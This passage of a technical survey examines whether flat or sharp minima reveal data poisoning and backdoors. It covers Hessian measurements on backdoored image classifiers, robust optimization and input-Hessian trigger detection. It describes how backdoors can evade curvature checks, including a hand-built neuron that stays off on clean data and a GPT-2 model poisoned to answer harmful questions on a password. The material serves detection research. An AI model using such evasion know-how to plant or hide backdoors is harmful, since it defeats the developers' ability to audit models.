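Like the trace, λ is an average over a whole dataset and can hide a few memorized examples. A forum post, *Interpreting Complexity*, therefore gives each example its own score, based on how much its loss rises under the sampling used to estimate λ. The post first describes a small network trained on MNIST with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong. The mislabeled images scored clearly higher, which fits the idea that memorizing an isolated example requires precise weights.

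A second test used a small language model, GPT-Neo, fine-tuned on children's stories and a few planted "trojans", trigger phrases paired with unusual completions. Of the examples listed, the four trojans scored between 270 and 364, and none of the seven normal passages scored above 218. The two groups' losses before the perturbation overlapped, so the loss alone would not have separated them. According to the post, however, simpler methods, such as examining the gradient on each example, can also detect trojans this conspicuous.

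These scores could help a developer find bad examples in a training set, but they would not expose a backdoor in a finished model unless the developer happened to test an input with the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses similar sampling to estimate how strongly each training example influences a model's behavior on a given input. That method also requires an input that the developer already has.

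## Can a bad minimum be exactly as flat as a good one?

A bad minimum can be exactly as flat as a good one. In linear regression, the loss has the same curvatures at all weights that fit the data exactly, whether they predict new data well or badly. Some neural networks have two fits that share the lowest possible Hessian trace, although one is right on every new input and the other is wrong on nearly all of them. In other problems, such as recovering a low-rank matrix from limited measurements, the flattest fit is provably the correct one. Much depends on whether a model can misbehave on new inputs without making its outputs on the clean examples more sensitive to the weights.

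### What the signs of the curvatures rule out

The signs of the curvatures often distinguish a minimum from a saddle point. A point w is an (a, b)-second-order stationary point of a loss L if

‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ a and h_min(w) ≥ −b

where h_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With a = b = 0, the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. This rules out strict saddles, which are stationary points where the loss curves downward in some direction.

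The definition puts no upper limit on curvature and does not depend on how high the loss is, so bad minima satisfy it as easily as good ones. Both minima of (w² − 1)² + 0.3w satisfy it, although one has a much higher loss. The point (−1, 1) of the network w₂ · relu(w₁x), where the loss is completely flat, also satisfies it.

### How false gradients hold a run at a saddle

Corrupted gradients can keep training from reaching even a second-order stationary point. Yin and colleagues give the example F(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Its gradient, w³ − w, has magnitude at most Δ when w is within Δ of 0. An attacker who can shift each gradient by up to Δ can therefore make it zero throughout this interval, so a run that starts there never moves. With Δ = 0.1, the loss stays near 0.25 instead of falling to 0. On the convex loss (w − 1)², the same attacker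 could stall the run at most 0.05 from the minimum, where the loss is 0.0025.

Small random jumps normally free a run from a saddle. Near a saddle of the form ½w₁² − ½c·w₂², exact gradient descent multiplies w₂ by 1 + ηc at each step, so any displacement along w₂ grows. But the attacker can cancel this motion wherever |w₂| is at most Δ/c. If the run jumps to a random point within distance r of the saddle, and q = Δ/(cr) is below 1, it lands in the strip with probability

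(2/π) · (arcsin q + q√(1 − q²))

This is 61% for q = 0.5 and 13% for q = 0.1. If q is 1 or more, the run cannot escape.

Yin and colleagues' method, ByzantinePGD, therefore uses larger jumps. When the reported gradient is short, it jumps to a random nearby point and runs gradient descent for a limited number of steps. If the weights travel far enough, training continues from the new position. If they don't after several jumps, the method stops. With high probability, the final clean gradient has length at most 4Δ, and the smallest clean curvature is no lower than −Δ^(2/5) · d^(1/5), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights. No method that uses only gradients with errors of up to Δ can guarantee a smallest curvature above −½√Δ.

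The guarantee is weak for large networks. With a million weights, d^(1/5) is about 16, and the constant includes a factor of 1,900 that Yin and colleagues did not try to reduce. Even without the guarantee, no curvature can be below −L_F, where L_F is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The proved bound improves on this limit only if Δ is below about 10⁻¹², even for a single weight.

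Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, remove the dependence on the number of weights by robustly estimating the Hessian as well as the gradient. As in Sever's setting, an adversary may replace any share ε of the sample. Provided the run stays within a bounded region, their algorithm finds a point where, with high probability,

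‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ O(σ_g√ε) and h_min(w) ≥ −O(σ_H√ε)

where L is the clean population loss, and σ_g² and σ_H² bound how much gradients and Hessians vary between clean examples. The drawback is that the number of examples must grow like d²/ε, which is 10¹⁴ for a million weights and 1% corruption. Li and colleagues also give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the square.

### When every second-order stationary point is good

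These guarantees settle whether a point is good only if the clean loss has no bad second-order stationary points. Li and colleagues list several problems that have this property, including phase retrieval, dictionary learning and matrix sensing. Matrix sensing is the task of recovering an unknown low-rank matrix M from measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩, where each Aᵢ is a known random matrix and the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries.

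If the clean measurements contain no noise, the algorithm recovers M exactly, even though the adversary can change both the Aᵢ and the yᵢ. This works because the clean gradients and Hessians vary less from example to example as the estimate approaches M, so σ_g shrinks, and with it the error σ_g√ε. But this guarantee holds only if the share of corrupted measurements is small, of order 1/(κ³r³), where r is the rank of M and κ is at least 36 times the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. Even for r = 1, 1/κ³ is at most 0.002%, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

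Nobody has shown that ordinary deep networks have this property, and some clearly lack it. Liu and colleagues trained networks first on random labels and then on clean data, and reached points that fit the clean data perfectly but did badly on new data. The clean training loss at those points was at or near its lowest value, so the signs of its curvatures could not have revealed the poor performance on new data.

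### Signs measured on corrupted data

The signs can also mislead a developer who measures them on the poisoned loss. Li and colleagues cite work in which an adversary creates bad second-order stationary points in matrix sensing just by adding correct measurements.

The choice of loss affects how far false data move the minimum. If three measurements of the same number are 0, 0 and 3, squared error is lowest at 1 and absolute error is lowest at 0. *Nonconvex Robust Low-rank Matrix Recovery* (2018) reports the same pattern for matrices, where outliers shift the global minima of the squared loss away from the true matrix, while those of the absolute loss can stay there.

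Absolute error becomes less reliable when the model has more capacity than it needs. Suppose that two unknown numbers are both 0, a model represents them as w₁² and w₂², and somebody falsifies the second measurement to 1. The average absolute error is

½w₁² + ½|w₂² − 1|

At the correct answer, (0, 0), the gradient is zero and the curvatures are 1 and −1, so a check for negative curvature would reject it. At the wrong answer, (0, 1), the loss is zero.

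Ma and Fattahi (2023), in *Can Learning Be Explained By Local Optimality In Low-rank Matrix Recovery?*, study matrix sensing with some corrupted measurements when the model allows a rank k above the true rank r. They prove that, for a symmetric d × d matrix, every correct solution is a strict saddle of the absolute loss if the number of measurements is roughly between dr and dk. With more measurements, the correct solutions become global minima.

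Training can still end at these saddles. In one experiment with d = 20, r = 3, k = 20 and 90 measurements, about 10% of them corrupted, many runs that started close to a correct solution converged to it. Ma and Fattahi conjectured that the kinks in the absolute loss explain this. Simple methods escape a strict saddle if it lies on a smooth surface and the loss curves downward along that surface but changes sharply away from it. *On the Absence of Identifiable Manifolds in Finite-Max Composite Optimization* (2026) proves that the correct solutions in matrix sensing do not lie on any such surface.

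### One Hessian for every fit

The size of the curvatures can be as uninformative as their signs. Take linear regression with one training example, x = (1, 1) and y = 2, and the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The weights (1, 1) and (11, −9) both fit it exactly. On the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 11. The Hessian is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | 1 |

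at both points, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.

The proof for any number of examples is short. The loss and its Hessian are

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

H = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The Hessian H does not depend on w, so all exact fits share it. The loss is exactly quadratic, so moving from any exact fit by δ raises the loss by ½δᵀHδ, however large δ is. The worst-case rise, the average rise and the basin volume are therefore the same at every exact fit.

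The labels don't appear in H either, so falsifying them doesn't change it. Suppose an attacker adds the example x = (1, −1) with the label 20. The only weights that fit both examples are (11, −9). If the correct label is 0, honest data would have led to (1, 1). The Hessian on the two examples is the identity matrix in both cases, and the Hessian on the clean example alone doesn't differ between the two cases either. A single correctly labeled test example at (1, 0) would expose the difference.

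Adaptive sharpness does separate the two fits, with a largest eigenvalue of 2 at (1, 1) and 202 at (11, −9). But this difference comes entirely from the size of the weights. If (11, −9) were the correct rule, the wrong rule would have the lower adaptive sharpness.

The same proof applies to a neural network if a developer freezes all layers but the last and trains that layer with squared loss. The frozen features replace x.

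### A flat minimum and its harmless twin

Flatness can also fail when the curvature does change from point to point. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, construct a convex loss whose training minima include a perfectly flat one that does badly on new data and a sharp one that does as well as possible. Each of the n training examples is a random string z of 2ⁿ zeros and ones, and the loss on an example is

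½ · max(0, √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + v²) − ρ)²

Here v is one additional weight, and ρ is a constant of at most ½.

A given position in the string is 0 in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ positions, the chance that at least one is always 0 is at least about 63%. When a position is always 0, the training loss does not depend on its weight. The following table compares three minima for ρ = ¼.

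| Weights | Training loss nearby | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Zero within distance ¼ | 0 |
| 1 at the position that is always 0, otherwise zero | Zero within distance ¼ | 0.14 |
| v = ¼, otherwise zero | Rises immediately in one direction | 0 |

The first two minima are equally flat at every distance, because the training loss does not depend on the one weight that differs between them. On new data, half of the examples have a 1 in the position which that weight multiplies, so the second minimum has a higher loss. The third lies on the edge of the flat region, so it counts as sharp, but it makes no errors on new data.

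This worst-case construction needs more than a billion weights for 30 training examples, and Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether far fewer would be enough. It still rules out a general theorem that flat minima of convex losses do well on new data.

### Low-rank matrices, where flatness finds the truth

Flatness is more informative when weights multiply one another, because the curvature then depends on their size. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (2022), Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues study models that represent an unknown matrix as a product LRᵀ. The factors L and R may have far more columns than the true rank requires, which allows many products to fit the measurements exactly. They define the flat solutions as the exact fits with the lowest trace of the Hessian, rescaled if the matrix is not square.

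With squared error, the trace at an exact fit is a weighted sum of the squared entries of L and R. The smallest sum of squares for any L and R whose product is a given matrix is twice that matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The flattest fit is therefore the one whose matrix has the lowest weighted nuclear norm, which tends to favor low rank. Moving scale from L to R cannot change the result, because the comparison covers every way of writing the matrix as a product.

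For example, suppose all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1 and a developer observes every entry but the bottom right. Any value for the missing entry fits the data. A model that fills in 1 can reach a trace as low as 12.0, compared with 13.9 for 0 and 16.0 for 2. Filling in 1 allows the lowest trace of any value, so the flattest fit is correct.

Ding and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every flattest fit equals the true matrix in several problems:

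- matrix sensing with random Gaussian measurements, and a variant in which each Aᵢ is the product of two random vectors
- estimating a covariance matrix from random projections
- learning a two-layer network that squares the values in its hidden layer, from Gaussian inputs and labels that a smaller network of the same kind produced

The number of measurements needed grows in proportion to the rank times the larger dimension of the matrix. For matrix completion, where the measurements are randomly chosen entries of the matrix, they prove only that the flattest fit is close to the truth, although their experiments suggest that the fit is exact.

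All these guarantees assume uncorrupted data. If someone changes the observed top-right entry of the 2 × 2 matrix from 1 to 5, every exact fit reproduces the 5, and the flattest one fills in the missing entry with 2.

A separate theorem does allow corrupted entries. In robust principal component analysis (robust PCA), one observes every entry of M + S, where M has low rank and S contains the corruption. The flattest fit recovers M exactly under these assumptions:

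- S has at most about d/(μr) nonzero entries in any row or column, up to a constant, where d is the smaller dimension of M and r is its rank.
- μ, which measures how unevenly the information in M is spread over its entries, is small enough for this limit to be useful.
- The loss allows for corruption whose absolute values add up to exactly the total in S, so the developer must know this total.

The attacker can make individual corrupted entries as large as they like. But the third condition means that flatness alone does not detect the corruption, because the loss already allows for it. The loss is also not twice differentiable, so Ding and colleagues measure flatness on a smooth approximation around each point.

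The theorems identify the flattest of all exact fits, but they don't give a threshold for judging one suspect model. To judge it, a developer would need to know the lowest trace that any exact fit can reach. In the problems where Ding and colleagues prove exact recovery, the developer can find that trace by solving a convex problem, but the solution already gives the true matrix.

### Two-layer networks with and without biases

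A small change in a neural network's architecture can decide whether flatness is informative. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 strings of 30 numbers, each number +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct label is the product of the first two numbers. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and searched for flat minima with SAM, which lowers the loss at a nearby worst-case perturbation of the weights.

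| Network | Do all the flattest fits predict well? | Result of training with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, with enough examples | Perfect on new inputs |
| Biases in the hidden layer | No | Flat, but poor on new inputs |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Good on new inputs |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Almost perfect on new inputs |

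Batch normalization divides each neuron's output by its typical size over the training set, while layer normalization divides all hidden outputs for one input by their combined length. The theorem for batch normalization requires a training set that pairs all four combinations of the first two numbers with each pattern of the others. SAM found a good solution even when the training set didn't meet this condition.

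The proofs use a formula for the trace when a network f fits its data exactly under squared loss:

tr(H) = (2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how strongly the output on example xᵢ responds to each weight. In a network with biases, a good fit and a terrible one can have equally small responses. Simplified versions of both are easy to write down for d = 30.

The good network has four hidden neurons, one for each pair of signs s₁ and s₂:

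relu(r(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ − 1)), with output weight s₁s₂/r

The memorizing network has one hidden neuron for each training example xᵢ:

relu(r(xᵢ·x − 29)), with output weight yᵢ/r

The product xᵢ·x is 30 if x equals xᵢ and at most 28 otherwise, so each of these neurons is active on only one input. The network outputs the correct label on its 100 training examples and 0 on the roughly one billion other possible inputs.

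In both networks, exactly one neuron is active on each training example, and its value is r. The squared length of ∇f(xᵢ) is then r² + 31/r², which is smallest at r = 31^(1/4), or about 2.36. At that r, both networks have a trace of 22.3, and Wen and colleagues prove that no exact fit can have a lower trace.

The largest eigenvalue is 0.22 for the memorizing network and at least 3 for the good one, so this measure wrongly makes the memorizing network look better. About 25 training examples rely on each neuron in the good network, so their contributions to the curvature add up in the same direction. The memorizing network has a separate neuron for each example, which spreads the curvature evenly over 100 directions.

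Without biases, a neuron cannot single out one example in this way. If it is active on x, it is inactive on −x, so it can be active on at most half of all inputs. A neuron that is active on many inputs affects the outputs on many training examples, which links flatness to performance on new data. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest networks without biases have an average squared error on new data of at most d/n, ignoring logarithms and constants.

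In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but it did much worse on new inputs. Its performance declined after 4,000 passes through the data. Wen and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced ReLU with a smooth function.

Layer normalization gave a different result. Some of the flattest fits memorize there too, but the one SAM found predicted almost perfectly. This remained true when Wen and colleagues limited the size of the first layer's weights so that the network couldn't become flatter simply by enlarging them. Flatness alone cannot explain why SAM reached the good fit, so some other aspect of the training must have helped. A good result from SAM therefore doesn't prove that curvature distinguishes good minima from bad ones in that network.

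### A switch that stays off on clean data

The memorizing network would fail any test on new inputs. A backdoor can be just as flat and still pass such a test. For example, one could add a fifth hidden neuron to the good four-neuron network:

relu(x₃ + x₄ + … + x₂₂ − 19), with output weight 10

This neuron is active only if all 20 numbers from x₃ to x₂₂ are +1. It then adds 10 to the output, and the network predicts +1 whatever the correct label is. About one in a million random clean inputs activates it.

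If no training example triggers the neuron, it stays off on all of them when the weights move by up to 0.18. Within that distance, the clean training loss is exactly what it would be if the output weight were 0, which would disable the backdoor. The gradient, the Hessian and the rise in loss under such perturbations are therefore identical with and without the backdoor. Someone who supplies finished weights can build this backdoor by hand without making the minimum any sharper. The example does not show that training on poisoned data would produce one.

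### Which features decide the outcome

When a model fits the clean examples exactly under squared loss, curvature can distinguish a bad minimum from a good one if the bad behavior elsewhere forces the outputs on those examples to be more sensitive to changes in the weights. In linear regression, this sensitivity is the same for all weights. In matrix sensing, a wrong matrix that fits the measurements needs larger factors than the true one, so the sensitivity is higher. In ReLU networks, the answer depends on whether a neuron can produce the bad behavior while staying inactive on most clean examples, which biases make possible.

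A bad minimum can more easily be as flat as a good one when the network has many inputs. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks trained on noisy labels and count a minimum as flat if its largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. They prove that the generalization gap of flat minima shrinks to zero as the number of training examples n grows, but that with d > 1 inputs, the worst-case gap shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving this lower limit takes 32 times as many examples with 9 inputs, and about 10¹⁵ times as many with 99.

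Neurons with large weights that are active on very few training examples cause the problem. The Hessian is an average over all the examples, so these neurons contribute little to it. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, training with a large learning rate produced many such neurons and a mean squared error of 1.105. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights reduced the error to 0.055. This agrees with the PAC-Bayes bound, which gives a useful guarantee for a flat minimum only if the weights also haven't moved too far.

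Practical deep networks combine features from both sides. Their layers multiply one another, which lets curvature vary with the function they compute, but they also have many inputs and usually have biases or normalization layers. So the theorems for simpler models do not determine whether a given poisoned network will be sharper than a clean one. A fault that uses the same neurons as normal behavior is more likely to affect the clean curvature than one that uses separate neurons.

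## Are backdoored models sharper than clean ones?

Some backdoored models are sharper than clean ones, but the evidence does not show that they generally are on clean inputs. In some experiments, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was above 500 for backdoored image classifiers and about 20 for a clean one. In other experiments, most backdoored classifiers were fairly flat on clean inputs, and some became sharper after a repair. The experiments used different data to compute the Hessian, which may explain much of the disagreement.

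### What a Hessian on clean data can miss

A backdoored network only has to change its output when the trigger is present, so the Hessian of the clean loss may show no sign of the backdoor.

Researchers can also compute the Hessian on triggered inputs, but the result then depends on which labels they use.

| Data used for the Hessian | Loss of a backdoored model | Near a minimum of this loss? |
|---|---|---|
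| Clean inputs, correct labels | Low | Yes |
| Triggered inputs, attacker's labels | Low | Yes |
| Triggered inputs, original labels | High | No |

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can use only the first kind of data. Results on the third kind are also hard to interpret, because large errors add a term to the Hessian that can have either sign. A large eigenvalue on such data therefore doesn't show that the model is at a sharp minimum.

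### Evidence for sharper backdoored models

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) proposed that backdoored models reach sharper minima because they have to learn two data distributions, one clean and one poisoned. The same team developed the idea in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

The main experiments used PreActResNet18, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Most attacks poisoned 10% of the training images. BadNets adds a small patch to an image, Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and Trojan uses a trigger designed to activate chosen neurons. The Dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image.

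The largest eigenvalue ranged from 514 to 718 across eight attacks before repair. The 2023 paper gives 20.1 for an unpoisoned model. The table shows four of the attacks before and after the 2024 repair.

| Attack | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Attack success rate | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 → 2.8 | 6,625.8 → 16.9 | 100% → 1.9% | 93.0% → 89.3% |
| Blend | 715.5 → 2.4 | 7,598.3 → 16.2 | 100% → 0.4% | 94.1% → 92.2% |
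| Trojan | 616.3 → 2.7 | 8,046.4 → 17.3 | 100% → 2.6% | 89.6% → 87.2% |
| Dynamic | 564.2 → 1.2 | 7,108.5 → 8.4 | 100% → 1.2% | 92.5% → 91.0% |

The unpoisoned model had 95.2% test accuracy. Across all 14 attacks in the 2024 paper, the backdoored models scored 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points lower on clean data. A developer with 1,000 trusted test images and a good clean reference would notice the larger drops without measuring curvature.

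Karim and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalue during training. The gap between the unpoisoned model and four backdoored ones became clear after about 100 passes through the data. The learning rate for the backdoored models fell tenfold at that point, and a lower learning rate allows sharper minima to remain stable. The drop could explain the timing, but it would not explain the gap if the unpoisoned model followed the same schedule.

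### What the repairs show

The 2023 method retrains only the last layer on a small set of clean images. It uses natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. The 2024 method instead minimizes

L(w) + a · tr(F) + (b/2) · Σ F̄ᵢᵢ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

where L is the loss on the clean images and a and b are constants. The trace tr(F) is the average squared length of the gradient on single examples. It is meant as a cheap substitute for the trace of the Hessian. The last term keeps weights that matter for clean images close to their values w̄ in the backdoored model, and F̄ is the Fisher matrix computed there. To save time, the method changes only the singular values of each weight matrix.

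The 2024 repair, using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, lowered attack success by an average of 95.9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.3 points across 14 attacks. On ImageNet, using 3% of the training data, it lowered attack success by an average of 95.4 points and clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The 2023 repair lowered attack success by 95.0 points and clean accuracy by 3.3 points across 13 attacks on CIFAR-10.

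Most of this improvement did not require an explicit penalty on sharpness. Across eight attacks, Karim and colleagues reduced the average success rate from 99.7% to 4.6% without the tr(F) term, and to 1.5% with it.

Fine-tuning without such a penalty may still flatten a model. In the 2023 experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole BadNets model lowered its largest eigenvalue from 573.8 to 4.4 and its attack success rate to 4.9%. Fine-tuning only the last layer left them at 556.1 and 98.3%. Flattening and backdoor removal occurred together, but both could result from how much the fine-tuning changed the network.

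A more direct test uses an attacker who knows about the defense and adds a sharpness penalty while implanting a BadNets backdoor. The penalty weakened the backdoor but did not prevent it. At the strongest penalty tested, the attack still worked 76.0% of the time, and clean accuracy was 91.7%.

The repair figures also need independent confirmation, because the two papers report some of the same numbers for different methods. For the four attacks in the table, the 2023 and 2024 repairs have identical eigenvalues, traces and attack success rates, although they change different weights. The 2024 results for ANP, a method that prunes neurons, also have the same digits after the decimal point as the 2023 results for full fine-tuning in all 16 entries. With BadNets, for example, the eigenvalues are 8.42 and 4.42, and the traces are 45.36 and 25.36. Separate experiments would almost never match in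 this way, so neither paper should count as independent confirmation of the other.

### Which data produced the high readings?

Karim and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they computed the Hessian on the clean training set. The 2024 paper describes using a single batch of 200 training images, including triggered images with their original labels. Yet both papers report the same eigenvalues and traces before repair for the four attacks they share, so it is unclear which data these values were computed on.

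This difference could explain the whole result. Suppose the backdoored model's loss on clean images has a curvature of 20 in some direction, about the same as the largest eigenvalue of the unpoisoned model. If 10% of the batch carries the trigger, the loss on those images must have a curvature of about 5,560 in that direction to bring the average to 573.8. The backdoored model could then be no sharper than the unpoisoned one on clean images.

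### What the 2024 theorem proves

The 2024 paper supports its claim with a theorem about two limits. The first, L_c, is the fastest rate at which the loss gradient on a clean example can change as the weights move. The second, L_b, is the corresponding rate for a triggered example with its original label. The theorem states that L_c is smaller than L_b, and that L_b limits the curvature of the backdoored model's loss on the two kinds of examples together:

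h_max(w) ≤ L_b for every permitted w

The argument for L_c < L_b is informal. On a triggered image, a backdoored model confidently gives the attacker's answer, so the gradient for the original label is large. The proof then assumes that a small change to a few trigger-sensitive weights would make the model ignore the trigger and answer correctly, and that the gradient on that image would become small while the gradients on clean images hardly changed. Many backdoored networks may behave this way, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

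Even if L_b is larger, the theorem does not prove that the curvature is higher at the point where training stopped, because an upper limit can be far above the actual value. For the one-weight function (w² − 1)² + 0.3w, the curvature between w = −1.5 and w = 1.5 reaches 23, but it is only 8.9 at one minimum and 7.1 at the other.

L_c and L_b apply to all permitted weights, so neither depends on which minimum training reached. If a clean and a backdoored model have the same architecture, their loss on clean images is the same function of the weights and has the same limit L_c. The theorem therefore cannot show that either model is sharper on those images.

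### Flat backdoored models and sharp repaired ones

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) computed separate Hessians for clean and triggered images, each from 1,024 images. It also used PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning.

On clean images, most of the backdoored models were at relatively flat points. The exception was the model attacked with WaNet, which slightly warps each image. That model's largest eigenvalue was 176.2. The backdoored models were compared only with each other, so this result does not show that they were as flat as an unpoisoned model.

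The results on triggered images depended more on the attack. Models attacked with LF, SIG and TrojanNN, which use the same trigger for every image, were even flatter on triggered images than on clean ones. Models with triggers that vary from image to image, such as WaNet and Input-Aware, could be very sharp there. BadNets uses a fixed patch but still produced a sharp result. *BackdoorBench* suggests that a strongly activated path through the network may be responsible.

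The team then applied four defenses to models with BadNets and Blend backdoors. Curvature generally rose after the repair, especially with two of the methods:

- ANP, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights
- ABL, which identifies suspicious training examples and then trains the model to unlearn them

The landscape on clean images was flat with the other two defenses, NC and NAD, which fine-tune the model. An earlier version of the paper links ABL's effect to its unlearning. Pruning could raise curvature by making the model less confident on clean images, but the experiment did not test this.

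A repair can therefore make a model measure as sharp, and a developer who rejects sharp models might reject one whose backdoor is already gone. The direction of the change also conflicts with the 2024 paper by Karim and colleagues, in which models repaired with ANP had largest eigenvalues of only about 8 to 11. However, that paper's ANP figures are among those that closely match the earlier fine-tuning results, so they are weak evidence against *BackdoorBench*.

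*BackdoorBench* also warns that the Hessian on triggered images does not meaningfully measure a repaired model's sharpness, because the gradient on those images is no longer close to zero. The same objection applies to a backdoored model when researchers give triggered images their original labels, as Karim and colleagues did in their 2024 paper.

### Why the results disagree

Architecture probably does not explain the conflict, because both teams used the same one in their main experiments. The choice of attacks does not fully explain it either, because both teams measured BadNets, Trojan, SIG and Input-Aware (which Karim and colleagues call Dynamic). One team found eigenvalues above 500 for all four, while the other singled out WaNet, at 176.2, as unusually sharp on clean images.

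The data used to compute the Hessian are a more likely cause, since triggered images with their original labels could produce high values even if clean curvature hasn't changed. Sample size may matter too, because a few poorly fitted images can affect the largest eigenvalue more in a batch of 200 than in one of 1,024. Differences in learning rate, training length or confidence could add to the gap.

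Neither set of results shows how much sharpness varied between repeated runs of the same attack. If the figure of 573.8 describes clean images, it is about 29 times the unpoisoned model's value, which would be hard to attribute to ordinary variation. Confirming a smaller difference would require training many clean and backdoored models from different random seeds. Karim and colleagues also examined other architectures and a 12-class subset of ImageNet, but the ImageNet plots compare backdoored models before and after repair, so they don't establish the normal range for clean models.

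The experiments also don't test very low poisoning rates. A model that fits triggers on 10% of its training images may change more than one that learns a backdoor from a tiny share of its data. Even if the high sharpness readings are correct, they may not apply to the attacks that are hardest to detect by testing clean accuracy.

### Looking at the input instead of the weights

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, argue that curvature with respect to the weights is the wrong measure for many backdoors. Training on poisoned data can move the weights far, while the trigger may be only a small change to the input. They therefore study the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input.

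In linear regression, the weight Hessian depends only on the training inputs, so adding a small trigger to a small share of them changes it only slightly. For a loss of ½(y − β·x)², where β contains the learned weights, the input Hessian is ββᵀ, so it depends on what the model has learned, including the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

The same reasoning predicts a large eigenvalue in a classifier. Suppose a ten-class model gives the attacker's class 99% probability on a triggered image and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The correct class then has a probability of 0.11%, so its loss is about 6.8. If the loss and its gradient were near zero without the trigger, and the loss rises quadratically, the curvature in the direction of the trigger δ is

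2 × 6.8 / ‖δ‖²

For a trigger that changes four pixels by 1 each, ‖δ‖² is 4 and the curvature is 3.4. The same trigger hardly changes the loss of a clean model, so the curvature in the trigger's direction should be close to zero.

Granziol and Flynn also analyze regression on random inputs that contain no information about their labels, +1 and −1. An attacker adds a trigger of length a to a share λ of the examples and changes their labels from −1 to +1. With many examples and no regularization, the average output on a new triggered input is

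a²λ / (1 + a²λ)

The published formula is twice as large, but with these labels, a very strong trigger should bring the output to 1, not 2.

A backdoor in this model can work without dominating the input Hessian. Suppose each input coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the trigger has length 3, and 1% of examples are poisoned. If the ratio of input coordinates to examples matches MNIST's, the model gives triggered inputs a positive output about 76% of the time, compared with 50% without poisoning, but only about 5% of the squared length of β lies in the trigger's direction.

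Experiments on real data gave similar results. Granziol and Flynn added a small cross to 10% of the MNIST training images that were not zeros, labeled those images as zeros, and trained a linear softmax classifier on the data. The trigger worked on 79.8% of the test images that both the clean and poisoned models classified correctly without it. Poisoning raised the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian only slightly but raised that of the input Hessian much more. The top eigenvector of the input Hessian clearly showed the trigger. Removing each image's component along that eigenvector made the attack much less effective and reduced clean accuracy only a little.

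The signal was weaker in deeper networks. As the researchers reduced the share of poisoned data for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the signal faded well before the attack stopped working. With one learning rate, poisoning 0.1% of the data still gave an attack success rate of 77.2%. The trigger was harder to locate on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and the signal again disappeared at low poisoning rates.

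They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained the password "masterofthemanor". In the top eigenvector of the input Hessian, the password's first token rose from rank 37,823 in the clean model to rank 63 in the poisoned one. The other four tokens also moved into the top 100. But the highest-ranked token had about 40 times as much weight as any of them, so someone who didn't know the password would have many other tokens to check first.

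The theory covers linear models and triggers that add a common signal to the poisoned inputs, but not warping attacks such as WaNet. A neuron that stays off on clean inputs and on small changes to them also escapes detection, because it changes neither the input Hessian nor the weight Hessian on clean data. Granziol and Flynn also cite earlier work in which attackers produced backdoors with weight-Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller by editing the weights directly.

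## Does repeated perturbation catch what a single measurement misses?

Repeated perturbation on small batches can catch disagreement between examples that an average over the whole dataset hides. In published tests, a score built this way separated faulty models from good ones much more strongly than a single full-dataset measurement. But much of the gain may come from the small batches rather than the repetition. The score also differed between honestly trained models that used different optimizers, so a high value alone is not evidence of poisoning.

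### Why first-order sharpness misses poisoned minima

Finding the worst perturbation of the weights takes a search, so many methods use a shortcut that treats the loss near w as a straight slope. The worst direction is then the direction of the gradient, and within a radius ρ the loss rises by

ρ · ‖∇L(w)‖

First-order sharpness is the length of the gradient multiplied by the perturbation radius ρ. At a stationary point of the clean loss, the gradient over the full clean dataset is close to zero, so first-order sharpness is too, for good and poisoned models alike. If the gradient has length 0.001, the largest curvature is 100 and ρ is 0.05, first-order sharpness is 0.00005, while the curvature alone would allow the loss to rise by about 0.125. The adaptive version multiplies each entry of the gradient by the size of its weight, so it is also close to zero at these points.

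The gradient at such a point is often nonzero on a small batch, because the gradients of a few examples may not cancel out as they do across the full dataset.

### Examples that cancel out

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that networks generalize well when similar examples have similar gradients, since each training step then helps many examples at once. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measure this agreement by

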